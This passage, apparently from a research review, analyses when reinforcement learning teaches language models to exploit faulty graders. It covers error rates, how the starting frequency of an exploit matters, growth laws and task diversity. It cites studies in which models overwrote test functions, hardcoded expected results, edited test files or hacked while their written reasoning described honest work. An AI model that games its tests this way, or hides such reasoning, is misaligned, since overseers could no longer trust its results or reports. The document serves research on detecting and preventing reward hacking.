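A growing hacked share doesn't always mean the model gives fewer correct answers. If the grader accepts 50% of outputs and 30% of those are wrong (the hacked share), then 35% of all outputs are correct. If acceptance rises to 60% and the hacked share to 45%, correct outputs fall to 33%. If the hacked share rises only to 40%, they increase to 36%.

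Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a simple policy picks a response to each prompt. When the share of hacked responses started at 10%, reward and correctness both improved. When it started at 30%, correctness improved and then declined while the reward kept rising. When it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. The grader and its errors were the same each time, so the different outcomes came from the starting policy.

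They also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the rest were wrong. The starting model had been trained on a mix of 30% correct outputs, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected outputs. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of outputs on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. One likely reason is that copying the hint always passes, whereas trying to apply the rules can fail. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted outputs for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of outputs were correct.

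The condition can change during a run, so a developer can't predict where the run will end by calculating it only at the start. The derivation also assumes no false negatives and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Errors matter only when they drive updates

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a measure that predicts damage better than the error rate. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and a program can compute exactly which of them determined the decision, so the researchers could compare each faulty grader's scores with the truth.

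For each grader, they measured the *selection error* $s$, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then multiplied this by $u$, the share of training steps in which the outputs in a group got different rewards, since the policy learns nothing from the other steps. In the main set of runs, the loss in true score was roughly proportional to the product:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

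The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for graders that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. Overrating therefore did more than twice as much damage for the same number of effective errors. When a grader overrates an output, the policy can earn more reward by producing others like it, while underrating good work mostly loses part of the training signal.

Two of the graders show why $u$ matters. One checked only whether the model named the right decision, so it picked the better explanation no more often than chance, a selection error of 50%. Almost every output soon got full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 steps. Its true score, out of a maximum of 1, ended up 0.16 lower than with exact grading. The other grader checked whether the listed features were enough to determine the decision. Its selection error was only 21%, but it lowered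 the true score by about 0.22. The model learned to list nearly every feature, which always passes, and in one example from late in training it cited eight when only three mattered.

The formula does not transfer well. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted it after the main runs, and when they repeated the experiments with different software, the coefficients were about 0.57 and 0.18. With $s$ at 0.2 and $u$ at 0.6, the predicted loss for a grader that overrates is 0.22 in the original setup and 0.07 in the repeat. Overrating was again more harmful, though the size of the difference is very uncertain.

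Random errors were also more harmful here than in most earlier experiments. In two runs, the grader had a 15% chance of misreading each of the ten features, so it misread at least one feature in about 80% of outputs. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in the other.

A grader can do more damage to a model that starts out better. At first, the grader that rewarded long lists of features did no clear harm to one small model, Phi-3.5-mini. After more preparatory training raised the model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the same grader lowered its final score by 0.087.

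#### How large must an error be to attract the policy?

Some grader errors do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy trained on a single prompt with exact updates. If the grader overrates a worthless output at 0.3 when the policy's average reward is 0.5, training still makes that output less likely. In this setting the average reward never falls during training, so an output that starts below the average stays below it.

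To be exploitable, an error must therefore be large enough to lift the output's score above the average of the policy's other attempts. This minimum size rises as the policy improves. When the other attempts tie, as in the earlier GRPO examples, even a tiny error is enough. According to the analysis, a low-scoring output can still become more likely if it shares features with high-scoring ones that are becoming more likely.

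Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces are harmless as well. Suppose a faulty grader differs from a perfect one only on a set of outputs with starting probability $\pi_0$. Shang and colleagues prove that the two resulting policies stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to training time $T$ if

$$\pi_0 \le \frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the reward and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The distance between the two policies is the largest difference in their probabilities for any set of outputs. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the other quantities are 1, the starting probability must be below a limit of about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers the limit to about four in 100 billion. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only for extremely rare exploits or short runs, although many exploits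 above the limit may also be harmless in practice.

Some grader errors even help training. If the policy often produces mediocre outputs and rarely produces the best one, scoring the mediocre outputs accurately can keep it producing them for a very long time, while wrongly giving them a low score can speed up learning. In the clock-change task, partial credit for code that handles only ordinary dates could therefore slow a model's progress towards the full solution, even if the code deserves that credit.

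### Would reasoning about the grader have found these exploits?

All of these studies track outputs and rewards. They don't test whether a model that wrote "Certainly", copied a hint or listed too many features was reasoning about how its answer would be scored.

The planted words are also a poor test of such reasoning. Nothing about an arithmetic problem suggests that "python" earns reward, so a model couldn't work this out until some of its outputs happened to contain the word. But a model can anticipate a missing clock-change test by guessing that short test suites leave out unusual dates. In the break-even formula, the chance $d$ of finding an error by reasoning is therefore close to zero for an arbitrary word but could be substantial for a predictable gap in the tests.

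Each experiment also used one flaw that worked the same way on every task, so a fixed habit was enough to exploit it. Even if someone had searched these models' reasoning and found no thoughts about the grader, that would be weak evidence about training on tasks with many different flaws.

The two measures that predicted whether a phrase would spread or fade, its starting frequency and its conditional advantage, could also apply to a passage of reasoning, such as a paragraph about what the tests might check. If reasoning about the tests tends to accompany good handling of edge cases, it could spread along with correct work, even where exploits rarely earn reward. If it mostly comes before a failed shortcut, it might fade as "let me verify" did, as long as it starts out rare. None of these studies measured either quantity for reasoning about the grader.

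## How does the rarity of such reasoning at the start raise the threshold?

The break-even rate comes from comparing two ways of reasoning that the policy already uses. Training reinforces only what the policy samples, so it has few chances to strengthen reasoning that the policy rarely samples. In a run of limited length, the grader's error rate may therefore have to be well above the break-even rate before reasoning about the grader spreads.

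### How many chances does a rare pattern get?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that grader-directed reasoning appears in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, and that each training step covers 256 tasks with 16 outputs per task. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one such output is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

If 1% of tasks have an exploitable error, 2,560 of the 256,000 groups in 1,000 steps are on flawed tasks. Grader-directed reasoning appears in about 41 of those 2,560. If that reasoning leads the model to find and use the error 60% of the time, as in the middle case, the model earns reward for an exploit in about 24 groups.

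The same run produces about 4,000 outputs with grader-directed reasoning on sound tasks, where it mostly loses reward. With the middle case's values, a 1% error rate is below break-even, so training would on average make the reasoning rarer. The careful reasoner would gain 0.0028 per episode at that rate, but all of that gain would have to come from those few groups.

If the reasoning is concentrated on flawed tasks, appearing in 1 of 10 outputs there and never elsewhere, its overall frequency is still 1 in 1,000, but it appears in about 2,100 groups on flawed tasks instead of 41. This could happen if models reason about tests mainly when a task looks impossible and impossible tasks tend to have faulty tests.

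### Two growth laws

How fast a rare pattern spreads depends on how its growth varies with its current share. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with grader-directed reasoning, $D$ its average reward advantage over task-directed reasoning, and $r$ the learning rate. Both growth laws below assume that $D$ is constant. They describe the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is −6.9 at a share of 1 in 1,000 and 0 at one half.

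Under *steady growth*, the log-odds rise at a constant rate:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = rD, \qquad T = \frac{6.9}{rD}$$

Here $T$ is the time it takes for the frequency of such reasoning to rise from 1 in 1,000 to one half. This is the two-mode form of the equation from Rad and colleagues, with a learning rate added.

Under *slow-start growth*, the policy follows plain gradient ascent on its average reward. In the simplest version, one adjustable number sets the log-odds through a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

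$$\frac{dz}{dt} = rD\,p(1-p), \qquad T = \frac{1}{rD}\int_{-6.9}^{0}\frac{dz}{p(1-p)} \approx \frac{1{,}000}{rD}$$

(If each way of reasoning has its own adjustable score, both scores move and the time halves.)

The two times differ by a factor of almost 150 because of the extra $p(1-p)$. Plain gradient ascent moves the log-odds in proportion to the pattern's contribution to average reward, and a pattern that appears in 1 of 1,000 outputs contributes very little. Steady growth requires an update that compensates for this rarity, as natural gradient methods do.

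GRPO only partly compensates for this rarity. As shown earlier, the only successful output in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, so on tasks where every other attempt fails, the average push towards a very rare exploit is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this push larger, but it is still proportional to $p$. Sampling 64 outputs per task instead of 16 would roughly double the push.

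#### What a fixed training budget does to the threshold

Suppose a run is just long enough for the reasoning's share to grow from 0.1% to 50% when 10% of episodes are flawed. If 4% are flawed, the middle case's reward advantage is about a seventh as large, as calculated earlier. Under steady growth, the share would then reach only about 0.25% by the end of the run. A developer who checked a few hundred outputs would probably see no change.

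The next table shows, for each starting frequency, the error rate needed for such reasoning to reach a frequency of one half by the end of the run. The learning rate in each column is set so that this threshold is 10% when the starting frequency is 1 in 1,000.

| Starting frequency | Steady growth | Slow-start growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
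| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 72% |

Under steady growth, making the reasoning ten times rarer raises the threshold by two or three percentage points. Under slow-start growth, rarity makes little difference as long as the reasoning starts at a frequency of about 1 in 100 or higher, but if it starts out rare enough, the threshold can't be reached.

#### Which law is closer to real training?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) has data for a rough comparison. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each training run secretly rewarded a single word. The table shows how many steps passed before half the stories contained the word. The last two columns are predictions from the growth laws, with the learning rate set to match the result for "midnight".

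| Word | Starting frequency | Steps observed | Steady growth | Slow-start growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 84 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 28 | 160 |

Steady growth fits the two more common words. The three rarer words took longer than steady growth predicts but less time than slow-start growth predicts. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100.

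The fit is loose. The three lowest frequencies match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the true values could be quite different, and Prime Intellect reports no repeat runs. It concludes that rarer hacks are learned more slowly, but that no frequency is low enough to be safe. The data support this down to a frequency of about 1 in 600, for a word that earned reward every time it appeared.

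### How quickly do models find a loophole?

Coding experiments show that an exploit can start in about 1 in 1,000 outputs and still take over quickly if it works on every task. In one benchmark of LeetCode problems, the prompt names the function that will test the solution. A model can write its own function with that name, which then replaces the real tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B did this or tried to in 0.09% of its outputs. With 256 outputs per step, that is about one attempt every four steps. The model nevertheless learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps.

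If only 1% of the problems had this loophole and attempts did not lower the reward on the others, $D$ would be a hundredth as large. Under either growth law, the same change would then take 8,000 to 10,000 steps. A model that could tell which problems had the loophole might learn to exploit it much sooner.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the same kind of loophole and a second one in 325 training runs. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often at the start reached onset later than others that hacked less often. This is consistent with the word experiment, which kept the model and prompt the same and changed only the rewarded word. Even with the same starting policy, onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs sampled per problem. Sampling more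 outputs per problem could make onset earlier, as the GRPO calculation would suggest.

Chance also affects onset. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, their predictions were off by 24% on average.

Their second loophole let a program pass by handling only the example tests shown in the prompt. Many outputs did this by mistake, with incorrect code, and far fewer did it by hardcoding the expected results into the program. Yet hardcoding eventually dominated. So an exploit can start out much rarer than an honest mistake that earns the same reward and still overtake it, perhaps because hardcoding is easier to repeat on new problems.

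#### Biases planted in a judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found much more variation in the time to discovery. They trained Qwen3-4B against a judging model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output had a particular feature. The table gives the step at which the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs and had visibly inflated the reward.

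| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following tasks | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A set structure | 301 | Never |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model never exploited two of the eight biases because the features were too rare on those tasks, but they didn't test this. For the other six, the model started exploiting a bias later when its feature was less associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise, for instance, was more common in poor answers. This pattern resembles the role of conditional advantage in the trigger experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

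Features were discovered earlier with a larger bonus, but those with a weaker link to good answers still took longer to emerge. The bonus had almost no effect on how fast a feature spread after discovery. The prevalence of the set structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When asked directly for this structure, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Neither growth law accounts for this, since both predict that a larger reward advantage speeds up growth. An exploit that is hard to carry out can spread slowly even when it earns a large reward.

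#### Priming with a few examples

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, changed what models had seen before reinforcement learning. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but the model could also edit the problem or the test file. Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, two learned to hack. The researchers then tried the other six again, first training them to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

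After this priming, two of the six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and hacks peaked at 80% to 90% of their outputs. Two others reached rates below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Priming therefore raised the number of these six models that hacked heavily from zero to two. Comparing two of six with the earlier two of eight would hide this effect, because the six exclude the two models that hacked without priming.

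All of the primed models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, so a low measured rate didn't show which ones were about to change. A test of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing a behavior that occurs in 1 of 1,000.

In a further experiment with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the priming set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking began latest in the 5% runs. In Llama-3.2-3B, it eventually reached about 80% of outputs at every starting share, so the share affected only the timing. In the two Qwen models, hacking also leveled off at a lower rate in the 5% runs.

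Priming also affected which exploit a model learned. The primed Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check in the test file. The unprimed Qwen2.5-3B instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

### What if early attempts fail?

Both growth laws assume a constant reward advantage, but an exploit may not work at first. From the first training step in *From Rebound to Remedy*, many outputs tried to replace the tests, so rarity wasn't the obstacle. Most attempts failed because the model wrote new tests that its own program couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, it mostly went back to solving the problems. From about step 25, it replaced the tests with simple print statements, which always pass, and this version of the exploit became dominant. The pattern appeared in all five repeat runs of both models.

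The working version of an exploit therefore has to be common enough. The same applies to reasoning about the grader, which may be frequent but mostly wrong. $D$ then starts out negative, and training suppresses the reasoning unless the model gets better at it first.

As described earlier, the return to hacking came sooner when correct solutions contributed less to the updates. Two other results suggest that the supply of legitimate reward affects how long discovery takes. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. In another set of runs by Prime Intellect, the secret word took 77 steps to appear in half of the outputs when the model could steadily improve at its stated task. It took 38 steps when the task was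 nearly impossible, and 47 when the task was so easy that every output got full marks, which fits the earlier point about tied groups.

### Does reasoning about the grader make exploits easier to find?

A model that can work out where the tests are weak doesn't have to find the exploit by accident. How much this matters depends on how often the exploit turns up by accident anyway. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 outputs contains reasoning about the grader, and that this reasoning leads to the exploit 60% of the time. That gives 6 reasoned exploits per 10,000 outputs. If accidents produce 1 more, six of every seven rewarded exploits come with reasoning about the grader, and the updates strengthen that reasoning. If accidents produce 500, as a common bug might, only about 1 in 84 comes with such reasoning, and the updates mostly strengthen the bug.

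Some evidence suggests that the right reasoning can make a rare exploit much more common. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits that included no reasoning, let the copy write its own reasoning, and gave the beginnings of that reasoning to the original model. These openings led the original model to exploits more often than openings from unrelated models or from models prompted to write them. But the openings don't necessarily mention a grader, and the original model would seldom write them unaided. Early in training, the method also underestimated actual exploit rates by orders of magnitude.

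In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model trained with an imperfect test first reasoned about whether its answer was correct, then about what the test measured, and finally about how to exploit it. Reasoning about the exploit appeared roughly 60 steps before sustained hacking, which began around step 164. We would expect this order if the reasoning helps a model find exploits, but the order doesn't establish the cause. The share of truly correct answers peaked near step 100, at about the time this reasoning appeared, so a lack of further legitimate progress could have led to both the reasoning and the hacking.

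Models can also explore without training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play a series of games while keeping notes from one to the next. Three of the agents hacked, but they often found the exploit only after several games, some won and some lost. They were then much more likely to use it again. If a training episode is long enough for this kind of trial and error, a model could find, within that episode, an exploit that it would almost never produce at the first attempt.

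Other results suggest that models can find exploits without much thought about the grader. *From Rebound to Remedy* compared internal signals for taking shortcuts and for being evaluated. The shortcut signal separated hacks from other outputs almost perfectly, while the evaluation signal tracked hacking only weakly and inconsistently. The exploit was also simple, and many outputs attempted it from the start, so reasoning about the grader would have had little to add.

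### Does pretraining text raise the starting frequency?

Language models learn from text before reinforcement learning, and recent training text probably includes discussions of test suites, grading and reward hacking. A model trained on these discussions may already reason about its grader fairly often, which would shorten or remove the slow start.

Experiments that deliberately add to a model's knowledge suggest this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to repeat an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Some models learned about reward hacks from their prompts and others from synthetic documents, and the researchers saw consistent hacking across a range of models and settings. The priming experiment by Khalifa and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, because the same models had gone through reinforcement learning without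 hacking. But the models were primed with demonstrations of cheating on the same task they then trained on, which is a much stronger influence than scattered articles about graders.

The open-model experiment also complicates measuring how common such reasoning is. When training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, the models learned to hack while their written reasoning still described solving the problem. An exploit can therefore spread without visible reasoning about the grader, so counting such reasoning could miss some of what a model has learned.

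Ordinary pretraining, with no extra material, is often not enough. Six of the eight off-the-shelf models in *Countdown-Code* never learned to hack, and Qwen3-4B began with a hacking rate of 0.09% on the LeetCode loophole even though the prompt named the test function. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen3 models usually don't carry hacking over from one coding problem to another, whereas the GPT-OSS models did so much more readily after fine-tuning on examples.

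These experiments measured hacking, not how often untrained models reason about a grader, and none of them varied the pretraining text alone. How much a higher starting frequency lowers the required error rate depends on the growth law. In the earlier example, if pretraining text raised the frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the required error rate would fall from 12% to 10% under steady growth, but from 72% to 10% under slow-start growth.

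## Can errors on a few tasks shape reasoning on all of them?

A model uses the same weights for every task, so a reward earned on one task changes its behavior on others. If 3 of 100 test suites have a gap, training on those three could affect how the model reasons on the other 97, and vice versa. Two theoretical models of this influence are compatible, though they seem to predict opposite effects, because they describe different kinds of behavior. In one, sound tasks suppress a specific wrong answer that a few flawed tasks reward. In the other, training on more varied tasks makes a general habit of reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant.

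### How sound tasks suppress a wrong answer

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, studied a case small enough to calculate exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters was given 64 prompts, each asking it to multiply a pair of numbers from 2 to 9, and answered with one of the 100 two-digit strings. On each prompt, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong string.

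Li and colleagues held the false positive rate fixed and varied only the share $u$ of prompts on which the grader accepted the same wrong string. When $u$ is 1/64, each wrong string passes on a single prompt, and when $u$ is 1, one wrong string passes on all of them. The table gives averages over ten runs. The hacked share, the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong, is also averaged over prompts.

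| | Hacked share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| After, each wrong string passes on one prompt | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| After, one wrong string passes on all prompts | 0.160 | 0.840 |

Errors that were each specific to one prompt nearly disappeared, although the grader rewarded them every time. The gap between the last two rows is the solid finding. The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is less certain, because individual runs ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56 and the median was 0.11, below the starting value.

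To see where the gap comes from, suppose the grader accepts 37 as the answer to 7 × 8 but not to any of the other 63 prompts. When the model writes 37 for 7 × 8, it gets a reward, and training makes 37 more likely on that prompt and, through the shared weights, on others. But the model occasionally writes 37 for each of the other 63 prompts too, such as 3 × 4. It gets no reward for these answers, so training makes 37 less likely on those prompts and, through the same weights, on 7 × 8.

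#### The threshold

The balance of these pushes gives a threshold. Let $V$ be the pass rate, and assume it is the same on every prompt. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an accepted output has an advantage of $1-V$ and a rejected one has an advantage of $-V$. How much a prompt contributes also depends on how often the model writes the string there and how strongly an update on that prompt carries over to the others. The product of these two is the prompt's weight. If $A$ is the total weight of the prompts on which the grader accepts the string and $B$ the total weight of those on which it rejects it, the string becomes more likely when

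$$A(1-V) - BV > 0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{A}{A+B} > V$$

So a wrong answer spreads if the weighted share of prompts on which it passes is higher than the model's current pass rate.

The pass rate in these experiments started at about 0.475. With equal weights, a string that passes on 16 of the 64 prompts gets an upward push of 16 × 0.525 = 8.4 and a downward push of 48 × 0.475 = 22.8, so it becomes less common. A string that passes on 40 prompts gets 21.0 up and 11.4 down, so it becomes more common. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, the string that passes on 40 prompts gets 4.0 up and 21.6 down. An exploit can therefore become more common early in training and less common later, as the model gets better at the task.

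The condition doesn't include the number of different wrong answers the grader accepts on each prompt. When Li and colleagues varied both that number and $u$ by a factor of eight, $u$ accounted for 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the odds between wrong and correct answers, and the false positive rate accounted for 12%.

The weights can differ a lot from a simple count of prompts. Li and colleagues first trained the model on some examples of the accepted errors, so it wrote each wrong string mostly where that string would pass. For a string that passed on a quarter of the prompts, those prompts accounted for 68% of the model's total probability of writing it. In another version, the starting model wrote the string about equally often on all prompts, and training suppressed it even when it passed on half of them.

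The condition is a rough guide because it covers only the effect of a string on the same string elsewhere, and Li and colleagues found that other effects of shared weights are about as large. The condition correctly predicted the direction of the combined effect of other prompts for 70% of the individual prompts they checked.

#### Separate weights and different step sizes

A control experiment confirms that shared weights cause the difference. Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer and trained it only on that prompt. The hacked share then no longer depended detectably on $u$. Even when one wrong string passed on every prompt, the hacked share fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959.

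Whether the hacked share rises or falls overall depends on the step size, which sets how much each update changes the weights. The next table shows the average change with Adam, a standard training algorithm.

| Step size | Each wrong string passes on one prompt | One wrong string passes on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
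| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The first table used the smallest step size that earned nearly the best reward, usually 0.001. At three times that size, the universal error took over in every run, while the specific errors still faded. At 0.01, even the specific errors spread, and accuracy in those runs fell to 0.275. So sound tasks don't reliably suppress an error that passes on only one task. In every setting where training was stable, though, errors did better when they passed on more prompts.

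With GRPO in groups of eight, the hacked share ended higher than it started when the grader passed the same error on more than about 27% of prompts. With plain gradient steps, the threshold was about 7%. These values come from a tiny model doing multiplication and can't serve as estimates for language models.

A penalty for moving away from the original model removed the suppression. When each wrong string passed on one prompt, a strong penalty kept the hacked share at its starting level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

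The same mechanism affects which grader errors are worth repairing. In another experiment, the grader had one error common to all prompts and one specific error on each. Li and colleagues compared removing the common error with removing all the specific ones. Each repair eliminates 64 combinations of a prompt and a wrong answer, so they would count equally in an audit that tallies errors. Removing the common error led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the specific ones at the smaller step size, and 38 points higher at the larger one. Sharing parameters across prompts explains little of the difference at the smaller step size, because the gap was still 6 points when each prompt had its own parameters.

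Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why studies of language models disagree. In Zhang's MBPP study, the share of false positives didn't grow, and those false positives are specific to each problem. The test-file edit that took over in some *Countdown-Code* models works on every problem. But nobody has estimated $u$ for either study, and the two differ in many other ways.

### Why more varied tasks could favor reasoning about reward

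Grader-directed reasoning can lead to a different exploit on each task. *Physics of RL*, a post, proposes a mathematical toy model of when training on many environments (kinds of task, each with its grader) favors such general reasoning over skills that work in only one environment. The post calls the general pattern "reward-seeking". Its author explains in the comments that the term covers any case where a model thinks about the grading process and then optimizes for it, so it corresponds closely to grader-directed reasoning.

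The model sorts every episode into one of two types. On environment $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of episodes with grader-directed reasoning, $s^G_i$ the average reward in those episodes, and $s^L_i$ the average reward in the rest. The average reward overall is

$$R_i = p_i\,s^G_i + (1-p_i)\,s^L_i$$

The post calls $s^L_i$ the "local skill" because it consists of habits that work on that environment and may not help elsewhere. These habits can include honest work or a memorized exploit.

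Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of an adjustable number, so it stays between 0 and 1. Let $z_i$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the adjustable numbers for $p_i$, $s^G_i$ and $s^L_i$. If training follows the gradient of the reward, the post's description corresponds to equations of roughly this form:

$$\dot z_i = \alpha_z \sum_j T^z_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)\,(s^G_j - s^L_j)$$

$$\dot x_i = \alpha_G \sum_j T^G_{ij}\; p_j\, s^G_j(1-s^G_j)$$

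$$\dot y_i = \alpha_L \sum_j T^L_{ij}\; (1-p_j)\, s^L_j(1-s^L_j)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$, called "learnabilities" in the post, set how fast each quantity can change. Each $T_{ij}$ measures how much an update on environment $j$ also changes environment $i$ (transfer). The factors $p_j$ and $1-p_j$ in the last two equations mean that a skill improves only as often as the model practices it.

According to the first equation, grader-directed reasoning spreads while it earns more reward than the local skill. In a single environment, this can happen in two ways. The reasoning may earn more from the start, and the local skill may improve too slowly to catch up. Or the two may start out equal, and the model may improve faster at exploiting the grader than at the task.

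#### Critical diversity

With many similar environments, the equations reduce to the single-environment case with faster learning, and the speedup depends on how much updates transfer between environments. If updates to grader-directed reasoning transfer and updates to local skills don't, each added environment speeds up the learning of grader-directed reasoning but not of local skills.

*Physics of RL* defines *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which grader-directed reasoning dominates after training. This number is larger when such reasoning is rarer at the start of training, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

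A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose grader-directed reasoning passes 90% of the time on every environment, while the local skill starts at 20% and improves. All learnabilities are equal, and only the frequency of the reasoning transfers. If 1 in 1,000 outputs contains such reasoning at the start, the reasoning needs about 180 environments to take over before the local skill catches up. At 1 in 10,000, it needs about 1,800. This is the slow-start growth described earlier, where a rare pattern receives small updates and so needs more environments to take over. Under steady growth, making the reasoning ten times rarer would increase the number of environments needed by much less.

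The straight line also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty, learning speed and similarity to one another. The absolute numbers mean little because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep the results in a convenient range.

The author lists several unrealistic assumptions. One is that improving a local skill doesn't make grader-directed reasoning more successful, although a model that understands daylight saving could presumably also guess better what the tests check. The author also assumes that transfer from different environments simply adds up, that every episode is either fully grader-directed or not at all, that one number describes the whole tendency, and that the model trains on all environments at once. When the author instead tried a sequence of increasingly difficult environments, the results were qualitatively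 similar.

The most important assumption is about transfer between tasks, and transfer could instead favor reasoning that isn't about the grader. One commenter thinks context-specific drives could make effective strategies easier to notice and learn. Another points out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and doesn't involve reward, so a skill can be general without being about the grader. If ordinary problem-solving skills transfer as well as reasoning about graders does, a greater diversity of tasks helps both.

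### What does a cost change?

Another comment on the post proposes accounting for how hard skills are to learn. One general skill could be easier to learn than the many local ones it replaces, which would favor grader-directed reasoning whatever its starting frequency. But if that reasoning only works on top of local skill, because the model has to solve each task anyway, the additional skill isn't worth learning. The post excludes penalties for long reasoning.

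Token use and mistaken exploits suggest a simple extension, which is original to this reference. Subtract a constant $\kappa$ from the reward of every grader-directed episode. The first equation becomes

$$\dot z_i = \alpha_z \sum_j T^z_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)\,(s^G_j - s^L_j - \kappa)$$

and the other two stay the same. Grader-directed reasoning now has to earn at least $\kappa$ more than local skill, averaged over the tasks that affect it, before it can spread. Adding tasks speeds up its growth or decline but doesn't determine which of the two happens.

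Now suppose that only some tasks have an exploitable error. On those tasks, as in the earlier calculation, grader-directed reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and the local skill succeeds 20% of the time at first. On sound tasks, grader-directed reasoning scores 0.015 lower, the same loss as in the middle case. It initially appears in 1 of 1,000 outputs. The table gives the approximate number of tasks at which grader-directed reasoning takes over before the local skill catches up.

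| Share of tasks with an exploitable error | Tasks needed without a cost | Tasks needed with a cost of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | Never takes over |
| 2.5% | 7,300 | 250,000 |
| 5% | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 3,000 |

If reasoning about the grader carried no penalty, enough task diversity could make up for any error rate, however low. The penalty stops this reasoning from spreading at error rates below 0.015/0.7, or about 2.1%. Just above that rate, the reasoning loses its advantage once the local skill improves slightly, so it needs an enormous number of tasks to spread. These values come from invented inputs, but any constant penalty creates a minimum error rate.

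#### After the local skill catches up

Whether grader-directed reasoning lowers the reward also matters late in training. In *Physics of RL*, both skills can eventually reach the maximum reward. The difference between their rewards is then zero, and the share of grader-directed reasoning stays at whatever level it has reached. If grader-directed reasoning lowers the reward by $\kappa$, the difference becomes $-\kappa$, and training gradually removes that reasoning.

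If 999 of 1,000 outputs contain grader-directed reasoning, the model practices its local skills in only one, so those skills could take very long to catch up and may never do so within the run. They also can't catch up on tasks the model has never seen. Finding gaps by reasoning therefore remains an advantage as long as the developer keeps adding new tasks with new gaps.

If reasoning about the grader has no downside and earns the same reward as task-directed reasoning, their starting frequencies may decide which one training favors. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers a policy that chooses among three actions on a single task, two of them equally good. Whichever of the two is more common at first becomes increasingly dominant, as in the three-output policy of Moya and colleagues. The same applies to two patterns of thought that lead to equal rewards,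 so training would usually favor task-directed reasoning, which is far more common at the start.

### Why a habit can survive where a wrong answer fades

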